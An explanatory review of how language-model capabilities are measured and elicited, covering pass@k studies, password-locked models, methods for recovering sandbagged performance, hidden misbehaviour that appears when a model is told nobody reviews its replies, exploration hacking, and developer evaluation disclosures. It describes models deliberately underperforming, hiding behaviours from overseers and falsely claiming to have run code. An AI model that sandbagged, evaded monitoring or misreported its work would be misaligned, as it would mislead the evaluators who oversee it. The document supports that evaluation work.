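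This claim differs from the one Yue and colleagues dispute because the model also learned from the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model solves. Cai and colleagues did not test a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed.

Some of the base models' scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a much smaller DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% in single attempts. Perhaps a length limit cut off its answers or the grader failed to recognise them. If so, part of the improvement may have come from adapting to the test conditions. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places, listing Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on MATH500 after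 the training as both 63.9% and 46.1%.

### Questions that need two searches

Fine-tuning may be more likely to create new abilities when the task involves tools, because the model can act on what it finds. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest were "bridge" questions, such as one asking for the nationality of a film's director, where the model must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality.

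Zhai and colleagues used the same 200 problems to train one copy of a model by reinforcement learning and another on expert search records. Both copies then got 64 attempts at each of 100 new bridge questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

| Model | pass@1 | Solved within 64 attempts | Gained from base | Lost from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.3% | 77 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81 | 5 | 1 |
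| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.4% | 73 | 3 | 7 |

Here the model trained by reinforcement learning did slightly worse with one attempt and better with many, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the model had acquired new capabilities.

But a gap of four questions in 100 is small. Six questions changed status, and they split five to one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. The two trained models differ more clearly. Reinforcement learning solved nine questions that supervised fine-tuning missed, and missed one that supervised fine-tuning solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. However, this comparison uses a single training run for each method.

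Other results from the same experiment show how much the counts fluctuate. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 80, 78 and 81 bridge questions when Zhai and colleagues allowed up to two, three and five rounds of searching, although extra rounds should not reduce the number. A version saved 150 training steps earlier solved 78. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the trained model gained three and lost three.

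The supervised model's count may be lower partly because its searches had become less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried an average of 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

Zhai and colleagues' own explanation also makes the claim of new capabilities less clear-cut. They describe the training as reweighting strategies that the base model already used. On all five newly solved questions, the base model had found the intermediate fact but failed to use it properly in the second search. Both searches were familiar kinds of step, and training improved the link between them.

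### How many attempts count?

Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this set includes nearly every problem for any model whose next-token probabilities are never exactly zero, even UNIFORM, the imaginary program that picks tokens at random. Top-p sampling rules some answers out, but the boundary then depends on the tester's choice of p. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that an astronomically large number of attempts would make their measure meaningless, and they restrict their claims to numbers that are practical to run.

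A useful claim therefore includes k, the number of attempts. To have an even chance of solving a problem within k attempts, a model needs a success rate of about 0.69/k per attempt, which is 1.1% for 64 attempts, 0.27% for 256 and 0.07% for 1,024. A model that solves a question 1% of the time will still fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the five newly solved bridge questions.

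The number of attempts must also be low enough to rule out guessing. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. A multiple-choice test at k = 16 therefore can't distinguish a model with the relevant knowledge from one that guesses at random, unless the tester also checks the reasoning.

### How much information does training add?

Instead of counting attempts, Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model has to learn from its training data. They treat prediction as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the correct label probability q, an ideal code needs −log₂ q bits to record that label, which is 1 bit when q is 0.5 and 3 bits when q is 1/8. Excess description length, or EDL, is then

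EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th label just before the model first trains on it, n is the number of training examples, and L is the fully trained model's average cost per label on new examples.

Suppose a model learns to sort emails into eight categories from four labelled examples. It gives the correct category a probability of 1/8 for the first email, 1/4 for the second, and 1/2 for the third and fourth. Encoding the labels takes 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 bits. If the final model uses an average of 0.5 bits per label on new emails, four labels would take 2 bits. The EDL is 7 − 2 = 5 bits.

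Donoway and colleagues describe this as a message between two people who have identical copies of the base model and the same unlabelled emails. The sender transmits the labels one at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions. After each label, both people train their copies in the same way. Once the sender has transmitted 7 bits, the receiver can reproduce the sender's fine-tuned model. Five of those bits correspond to something the model can now predict about new emails.

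If the labels were random, each would take about 3 bits to encode both during training and afterwards, so the EDL would be about zero. Memorising them would not help the model label new emails, however long it trained.

EDL can distinguish between models that have the same loss before and after training. Suppose two models both start at 3 bits per label and end at 0.5. The first can already tell the kinds of email apart and needs only one example to learn what the user wants. Its EDL is 2.5 bits, however many examples follow. The second has to learn the differences, and its loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples. On average, its loss is 1.25 bits per example above the final value, so its EDL is 1,250 bits.

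The rate at which a model absorbs information during fine-tuning may also help to distinguish teaching a new skill from surfacing an existing one. In one of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, a task consists of many separate concepts and each example illustrates one at random. With 50 concepts, a model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. The information it absorbs per example rises as it approaches full coverage, then falls because later examples repeat concepts it has already learned. If fine-tuning only surfaces an existing skill, the model should absorb most of the information early.

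Learning an output format also produces an early burst, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. Otherwise a tester might think fine-tuning has revealed a hidden skill when the model has only learned to write "The answer is".

EDL depends on the training method, since a faster learning rate might lower the final loss while making early predictions worse. It is also an average over typical inputs. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs adds about 0.01 bits per example, so a rare skill, even a dangerous one, could barely change EDL. The toy models illustrate the idea but don't provide a threshold in bits above which fine-tuning is teaching a new capability rather than surfacing an existing one.

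The definition requires labelled examples, so it does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, but the same reasoning gives an upper limit on the information that rewards supply. Zhai and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with 16 attempts each, which produced 16,000 rewards of 0 or 1. Someone with the base model, the questions, the search tool and the random seeds would in principle need only those rewards to reconstruct the fine-tuned model, so the rewards supplied at most 16,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes.

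### Where surfacing and teaching overlap

Training very few parameters is another way to limit the information a model can absorb. In a separate 2025 study, Donoway et al. found that training only 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a base model and its fully fine-tuned version. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them can store at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. Most of the information needed to close that half of the gap must already have been in the model's other weights.

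Some existing skills may need more than 100 parameters to bring them out, so the rest of the gap does not necessarily come from teaching the model new skills. Suppose a model can already recognise 1,000 plant species, but a user wants it to answer with an arbitrary catalogue number for each. Specifying which number belongs to which species takes about 8,500 bits, even though the model learns nothing about plants.

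A skill learned from a small amount of training information was not necessarily there already. The rules of Go fit on a page, but programs that learned by playing against themselves surpassed the best human players. They needed little outside information because they could work out the consequences of the rules by practising. Yue and colleagues cite Go as an example of the kind of discovery they did not find in language models, and suggest that better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce it. A training run could then create a new skill from a few kilobytes of rewards, and a measure based only on information would misclassify it as surfacing.

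Skills built from existing parts are even harder to classify. The base model in Zhai and colleagues' experiment could search for a film and for a person, but on some questions it did not connect the two searches in 64 attempts. Training that supplies the connection adds a capability if the task is to answer two-step questions reliably, but if each search counts as a separate task, the training only makes the model combine capabilities it already had. Researchers avoid some of this ambiguity when they train a model to hide a skill, because they already know the model has it.

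## Can a model have a capability that ordinary prompts do not show?

A model that does badly on a test sometimes does much better with another prompt or a little more training. Such cases are hard to study because nobody knows the best score the model could reach. If a new prompt raises a model's score from 30% to 50%, a tester can't tell whether another prompt would raise it to 80%. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that there are also few known natural examples.

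In "Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models", researchers deliberately hid a capability. They trained password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

### Locking a capability behind a password

The training set pairs each problem x with two answers:

training set = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

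Both halves contain the same problems, so only the password determines which kind of answer the model should give. The weak answers came from a much smaller model, usually Pythia-1B. Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned this small model to imitate the strong answers, because otherwise its answers were often not real attempts at the task.

The locked model's accuracy with the password is then a known ceiling, and a tester can measure

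share of gap recovered = (accuracy after elicitation − accuracy without password) / (accuracy with password − accuracy without password)

If a model scores 45% with the password and 5% without it, an elicitation method that reaches 37% has recovered 80% of the gap.

The main experiments covered four tasks and used models with about 7 billion parameters. Separate problems served for locking, elicitation and testing.

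| Task | Locked model | Recovery with good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder | Nearly complete after a handful |
| Mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek Math | Nearly complete after a handful |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek Coder | Fast but incomplete |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral | Nearly complete after a few hundred |

Only text very close to the real password unlocked the model's mathematical ability. Prompts with worked examples, two simple jailbreaks and paraphrases of the password all failed, so a tester who relied on such prompts would have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics.

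### What a few demonstrations recover

Supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, often recovered most of the hidden performance on the tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more demonstrations because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model less information and is easier to memorise.

The shortfall on code errors came from the demonstrations rather than the lock, because the locked model could not imitate the reference explanations well. When Greenblatt and colleagues replaced those explanations with answers from the strong model, accuracy came close to the ceiling.

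Weak demonstrations caused a larger problem. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, made the locked models better than Llama-7B but often left them far below their ceiling, however many examples they received. This kind of test will underestimate a model's hidden ability if that ability exceeds that of the people or models who write the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues note that the same weakness affects Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

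When nobody can write good answers but a program can recognise them, reinforcement learning is an alternative. One of the methods they tried, expert iteration, works as follows:

1. The locked model writes one answer to each of 640 problems, without the password.
2. A program marks the answers and selects the best 64.
3. The model trains on those 64 answers, and the process repeats for up to 50 rounds.

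Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining errors, but did less well on mathematics. The locked model imitated answers from Pythia-1B, which were so poor in mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. When the weak answers were random tokens, training could not find good behaviour to reinforce. Reinforcement learning can therefore miss a capability when the model rarely shows it during training, which is also why it struggles to teach new capabilities.

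Unlocking also spread between skills. Demonstrations in algebra alone unlocked geometry, and a model locked on both code and mathematics improved on both after demonstrations of only one. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Recovery on MMLU varied more with the subject of the demonstrations. Harmless examples might therefore help testers reveal a dangerous skill, but fine-tuning for one purpose might also unlock another skill by accident.

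### Harder locks

A password lock trained only on outputs may be unusually easy to bypass. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a lock that was harder to bypass by adding circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal representations, as well as its output, to differ when the password is absent. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it runs, as ways to elicit the hidden capability.

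On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden capability of both the ordinary and the circuit-broken models, while steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the necessary access.

Steering may have failed because of how they applied it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set the activations to a particular value instead of adding to them. If h is the activation vector, v is the direction that separates the locked from the unlocked state, and t is the unlocked model's average position along it, the change is

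h → h − (h · v)v + t v

Across eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. In one model studied more closely, accuracy stayed low until the activations had moved about 61% of the way to the unlocked position, then rose sharply. A smaller push would therefore appear to have no effect. On the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for two Mistral models, but only 44% for a Gemma model.

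Le and colleagues' success depended on a few examples of the model answering with the password, which they used to calculate v and t. A real auditor would not have these examples. A version of the method that used no password recovered only about 28%.

Circuit-breaking was much harder to undo. On a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, their method recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although the model still worked almost perfectly with the password. On the version released by Hofstätter and colleagues, the method appeared to recover 89% of the gap when only the answer letter was scored. However, much of the model's text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35%. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how much usable capability a method has recovered.

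### Elicitation through attention heads

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) also intervened inside the model in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They first compared models told to answer honestly with the same models told to underperform, measuring which attention heads varied together across 400 questions. When the models underperformed, heads became less connected to others in their own group.

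Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections raised accuracy on MMLU from 24% to 53% in a test of Mistral-24B told to underperform. Switching off randomly chosen heads gave 22%. The gain was smaller, at 12 to 18 points, in another test that used all 13,228 MMLU questions. A second method used correct answers to train a small number of parameters at the selected heads.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested this second method on the locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. To find the relevant heads without the password, they compared the model's normal state with its state after a prefill, a phrase placed at the start of the reply that commits the model to answering correctly. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

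| Method | Password-locked, pretrained | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, pretrained | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a small adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
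| Training at selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Training at selected heads worked far better than ordinary fine-tuning on the password-locked models, but no better than putting examples in the prompt. It clearly beat every other method only on the circuit-broken instruct model. The poor results for fine-tuning do not contradict those of Greenblatt and colleagues, because they needed a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main comparison.

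The best method also varied between models that were merely told to underperform. Five examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU accuracy to 73.0%, compared with 70.3% from training at selected heads and 63.6% from full fine-tuning. The same kind of prompt lowered Mistral-24B's accuracy to 15.6%, while the two training methods reached 71.4% and 68.1%. A tester who tried only one method could have underestimated either model.

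### Skills that fine-tuning hides by accident

Developers usually fine-tune a model to add a skill, not to hide one, but other skills may disappear from its output. Kotha and colleagues proposed in 2023 that some of this forgetting is a mistake about which task the prompt is asking for. The idea can be written as

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task), summed over tasks

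Suppose a model recognises a translation request with probability 0.95 and then translates correctly with probability 0.9, so it succeeds 86% of the time. If fine-tuning on true-or-false questions lowers the first probability to 0.01, the success rate falls to about 1%, even though the model still translates correctly 90% of the time when it recognises the request. Such a drop would explain why the model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on RTE answered "True" or "False" to translation requests. If so, the model should translate again when requests look less like the fine-tuning data.

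Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for intact skills inside small models. In one experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

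The models often seem to have learned this shortcut, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper (a small change on top of an existing skill). When they used a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a. A simple classifier could also read the number of a's from the model's internal activations, even though the model no longer gave it as an answer. Fine-tuning can do deeper damage, however. Less of this information survived with a higher learning rate, and when the model had rarely practised counting b before.

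Larger models don't always recover so completely. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on 12 narrow tasks, such as classifying legal clauses or requests to a voice assistant. They then attached a small network to correct the model's final internal state. For nine of the tasks, they trained this network on labelled general questions, then used the trained networks to train a generator. The generator could produce a correction for a new model based on how fine-tuning had shifted its activations on 150 general prompts.

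For the three remaining tasks, the repaired models reached 93.4% of their base models' average score on 15 general benchmarks, despite large losses in mathematics and programming. The table shows scores averaged over those three tasks. HumanEval and MBPP measure programming.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 39.3 | 12.3 | 38.4 |
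| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 56.1 | 25.2 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MBPP | 63.8 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19.9 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 36.6 | 8.5 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 47.6 | 8.9 | 22.9 |

Incomplete recovery doesn't prove that fine-tuning destroyed the capability that wasn't recovered. The generator was not trained on the models it repaired, so a correction designed for each one might have recovered more. The MATH score of zero also suggests that the Llama models had stopped writing usable solutions, since a model that had only become worse at mathematics would probably still solve a few easy problems.

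The repair may also have added abilities that the model did not have before. On one multiple-choice benchmark, a repaired Qwen model scored 70.4, well above the base model's 51.4. The correction networks were trained on labelled examples, so the model probably gained some new knowledge of those tests. A fairer comparison would give the base model the same kind of extra network and training. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the 93.4% is recovery and how much is new learning.

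### Recovery or relearning?

When a model regains a skill after a little training, researchers often infer that it already had the skill before that training. But a model that never had the skill may also learn it quickly by building on related skills. The most direct check is to give the same training to a model that never had the skill and compare the two models.

Jain and colleagues did this with small models that write children's stories. They trained some models on stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then fine-tuned these models to write twists again, and fine-tuned a control model to write twists after original training that included none. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for the two fine-tuned models that started from the same low level.

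| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control that never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 3,000 steps the control wrote twists as often as the other models, so only the difference in learning speed can indicate whether a model already had the skill. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories, so the early gaps could be partly luck. The training loss is firmer evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

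In the letter-counting experiment, models that had rarely practised counting the letter b before fine-tuning relearned how to count the letter a modestly faster than a comparison model that had started out counting b, taking about 3,000 steps instead of about 4,500. Models that had practised counting b more often needed only 100 to 1,000 steps.

Relearning is a much less plausible explanation for the results on password-locked models. One worked program can't teach a model to solve hundreds of different programming problems, so the model must already have had most of the skill. Any further training might still weaken the lock, and Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the weak model's answers. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, far less than with good demonstrations.

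In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used comparison with a control to detect behaviours that a model can produce but rarely shows, such as failing to mention an obvious danger. Their results therefore concern dispositions more than capabilities. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave in different ways only when told that nobody would review their replies. Five control models always behaved well. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart with ten prompting attacks, which used prefills or asked the model to play a character.

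Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 450 examples of the bad behaviour, updating only a random fraction of the weights. When they updated 5% of the weights, each model with a hidden behaviour was faster than its control at learning to show it openly. The gap disappeared when they updated too few weights for either model to learn the behaviour, or so many that both learned it. Full fine-tuning could therefore make any of these models misbehave, with or without a hidden tendency to do so.

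The controls may have learned more slowly partly because their earlier training had taught them to behave well in every situation. A second experiment avoided this problem by comparing the original Qwen3-14B with seven models that other researchers had trained to hide behaviours. The difference was again clear when 10% to 20% of the trainable parameters could change. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. A tester also needs examples of the behaviour to look for.

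### How closely do locked models resemble ordinary ones?

A password lock is a simple rule, while an ordinary model may fail to show a skill for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models directly on strong answers, which may have made the hidden skill easier to elicit than it would be in an ordinary model. The weak answers included some successes for reinforcement learning to build on, but an ordinary model might produce none.

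They tested some of these concerns. In one variation, the models answered mathematics problems well in English but poorly in Spanish with a different notation, so the lock depended on an ordinary change of language and format. A few demonstrations unlocked these models too. In a toy task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned the skill before the lock, but they still needed only a small number.

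Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to hide a capability. Le and colleagues used it to train a small Qwen model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The model scored 85% on ordinary prompts and 4% on evaluation prompts, and their method recovered 99% of the gap. But when they trained models to underperform in longer written answers, the method failed on three of four without damaging the text. A direction fitted to models prompted to underperform recovered almost nothing from password-locked models, so success against one kind of suppression may not carry over to another.

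Natural cases provide less certain evidence. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but finding prompts that trigger this took an extensive search. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights, the model reached 64% of the fabrication level produced by full training. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. Safety training may have made those two harder to learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a hidden tendency.

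*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they have developed or reasoning about their situation. Testing a method on password-locked models can therefore show that it misses a capability known to be there, but not that it would find capabilities hidden in other ways.

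## What evidence does each claim about a model's capabilities need?

Showing that a model can't do something is harder than showing that it can, because no elicitation method is certain to reveal everything a model can do. Someone who says a model has a capability may mean any of the first five claims in the table below. Each needs its own evidence, as does the opposite claim in the last row.

| Claim | Measurement needed | Details to report | Common false inference |
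|---|---|---|---|
| It can do the task within k tries | pass@k, with a check that rules out lucky guesses | k, decoding settings, method of checking answers | The next attempt will probably succeed |
| It does the task reliably | pass^k on typical tasks | k, number of tasks, runs per task | A high average means consistent results |
| It does the task however people ask | Accuracy on each question under many wordings, formats and conversation layouts | Number and origin of prompts, template of the fine-tuning data | Repeating one prompt many times tests this |
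| It does the task under attack | Failure rate under a search that adapts to the model | Tries per test case, attacker's access and computing power, choice of judge | Surviving a fixed list of attacks means surviving new ones |
| This is the best it can do | Highest score across several elicitation methods, including fine-tuning | Methods, number of training examples, computing power, staff time | The highest score so far is the highest possible |
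| It can't do the task | Success no better than guessing after the same range of methods | The full elicitation effort, and the highest success rate that the results leave open | Failure with ordinary prompts means inability |

These claims are largely independent. For example, the security model that Fetterman tested was reliable on standard scripts but not on rewritten ones. A weak model could also have a low score and still resist every attempt to make it worse.

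### Why success and failure count differently

One success under a reasonable prompt can establish a capability, while a failure leaves open the possibility that another prompt would work. Bayes' rule shows how large this difference is. Suppose a tester initially thinks that a model is as likely to have a skill as to lack it. If the model has the skill, the test reveals it with probability e. If the model lacks the skill, it passes by luck with probability g. Then

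P(skill | pass) = e / (e + g)

P(skill | fail) = (1 − e) / [(1 − e) + (1 − g)]

If g is 0.01 and elicitation is poor (e = 0.3), a pass raises the probability that the model has the skill to 0.97, while a failure lowers it only to 0.41. With good elicitation (e = 0.9), the figures are 0.99 and 0.09. Better elicitation therefore strengthens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a pass.

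A pass is much weaker evidence when guessing is easy. On a single question with four options, g is 0.25, and with e at 0.3 a pass raises the probability only to 0.55. For a whole test, a tester can correct the score by assuming that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random:

share known = (score − g) / (1 − g)

After correcting for random guessing, a score of 40% on four-option questions corresponds to answering 20% of them correctly without guessing. This correction doesn't account for answers that the model memorised from its training data or took from the prompt, so the tester has to rule those out separately.

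A failure is hard to interpret mainly because nobody knows e, the probability that the test would find a skill the model has, for an ordinary model. Experiments on password-locked models provide estimates, but only for skills that researchers hid in a particular way. A tester who reports a failure can still describe the prompts, samples and training used, so that readers can judge how likely the test was to find the skill.

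One harmful answer disproves the claim that a model always refuses, but even a long series of refusals doesn't prove it, because a prompt that nobody has tried might still produce a harmful answer.

### One set of results and several claims

The following example is invented. A tester gives a model a large set of programming tasks, with one prompt for each task and a temperature of 1. The model always solves 62% of the tasks, solves another 35% with probability 0.8 on each attempt, and never solves the remaining 3%. Its scores are

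average success rate = 0.62 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.90

pass^10 = 0.62 + 0.35 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.66

pass@10 = 0.62 + 0.35 × (1 − 0.2¹⁰) = 0.97

The pass@10 score supports the claim that the model can solve 97% of the tasks within ten tries under these prompts, but a user who has to accept the first answer will get a working program only 90% of the time.

The pass^10 score supports a claim of reliability for about two thirds of the tasks, but it slightly overstates how many the model always solves. The model passes nearly 4% of all tasks ten times in a row by luck, although it has a one in five chance of failing them on each attempt. These tasks make up about 6% of those with a perfect record. Running each task 20 times would reduce that share to less than 1%.

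Pass^10 also refers to ten attempts at the same task. If a user tries ten different tasks once each, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.90¹⁰, or 0.35. A company that runs the same task every night needs the first figure, while a programmer with a varied workload needs the second.

Failing every attempt at a task is weak evidence that a model can't do it. Ten failures in ten attempts rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above 26%. Even a thousand failures would be evidence only about the prompt used. If a paraphrase raised the success rate to 50%, the claim that the model couldn't do the task would be false, even though the original scores were correct.

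None of the three scores shows how the model would perform with other wordings or under attack, or how well it could perform at its best. Further training might make it solve the middle group every time, which would raise its average to 0.97, and better prompts might let it solve some of the tasks it always failed.

### When elicitation gives an upper bound

Developers test models for dangerous skills partly to show that a model can't do much harm. This requires an upper bound, a score at least as high as any the model will achieve in use. According to a 2025 argument, elicitation can provide this bound under certain conditions. The tester first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. The tester designs a similar task, tries to get the model to perform as well as possible on it, and extrapolates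 from the result to the deployment.

An upper bound on a model's capabilities can fail because users are better at elicitation than the testers were. To prevent this, the testers need a red team (a group that acts as attackers) with at least as much skill and labour as the people it represents. A hundred full-time contractors may be a good substitute for a few lone attackers, but they can't represent everyone who might improve a model after its developer publishes the weights. If the weights stay secure, the developer can repeat the tests as prompting and training methods improve.

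A bound can also fail because the model itself performs better in deployment than in the test. Testers can try to prevent this by prompting a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with requests, including harmful ones. This gives an upper bound only under three conditions:

1. The testers have identified the ways in which the model might underperform. It might avoid causing harm, imitate a less capable human, or sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.
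2. Helpful-only training has removed most of these behaviours.
3. Any that remain are unlikely.

Helpful-only training can probably remove a general reluctance to cause harm, because the reluctance also appears during that training. But it may not remove sandbagging that affects only a few important tests. The 2025 argument therefore includes other possible evidence against sandbagging: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, or it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as a model trying its best normally would.

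The author doubted that models of that time could sandbag in such a targeted way, and so thought prompting was enough. That doubt is harder to maintain for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic's monitoring found no instances of sandbagging, so this is evidence only about what the model could do.

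Fine-tuning on the dangerous task requires less trust in the model's behaviour, but it works only if a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, this leads to a lower reward or a higher loss, and training then removes the underperformance.

Suppose a tester has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model sandbags only on the task of colluding with another model, that task has an even chance of landing in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on it. Adding more collusion tasks would solve this problem, but dangerous tasks are expensive to build.

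The reward or loss may also fail to penalise underperformance. Human graders might not notice that a model could have done better, and human demonstrations might teach it a worse strategy than its own. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. An agent trained to copy the humans might lose an advantage it would have in deployment.

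Even a good training signal may have too little effect. The testers may have too few demonstrations, or the model may acquire a skill during a task that lasts for weeks, which is hard to reproduce in training. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid the strategies that would earn rewards, so training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. A supervisor can sometimes overcome it by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it complies.

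Fine-tuning can also teach the skill it is supposed to reveal. That would undermine a claim that the model already had the skill. An upper bound on the model's capabilities would still be valid, but it could be too high and cause false alarms. According to a 2025 argument, even GPT-2 could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever its prompt contained a particular year, so training directly on that behaviour would make almost any model look dangerous. Testers can reduce this problem by making the training tasks less like the test tasks, but then the model may sandbag only on the test tasks.

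### What developers disclose

Anthropic's September 2026 system card provides some of the details these claims need. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has more safeguards. Anthropic states which model it used for each test, because Mythos better reflects the underlying capabilities, while Fable better reflects what most users will experience. Unless Anthropic notes otherwise, the results come from the final version of the model rather than an earlier stage of training. For other companies' models, Anthropic generally takes scores from those companies or from public leaderboards, so comparisons between companies may involve different prompts, decoding settings and numbers of attempts.

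The results also show why a claim should specify the prompt. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it handled such requests better on Anthropic's chat service, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

In a test of running political or commercial influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models already score near the top) and the targets were simulated people. A saturated test can support a claim that a model can do what the test requires, but can't show how much more the model could do.

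METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, met a similar limit in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026). The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not derive an upper bound from these results and reported that it would need more hard tasks to do so. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. The model still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it prioritised poorly in an open-ended research task.

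Later evaluations involved limited testing. Testers for METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) used five tasks and had access to the model for ten business days. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, with METR's own tests as a supplement. Anthropic could review and edit the text of both summaries before METR approved them. These details help a reader judge how much a failure in METR's tests would prove. Ten days may be enough to find an impressive success, but they leave little time to try many prompts and training methods.

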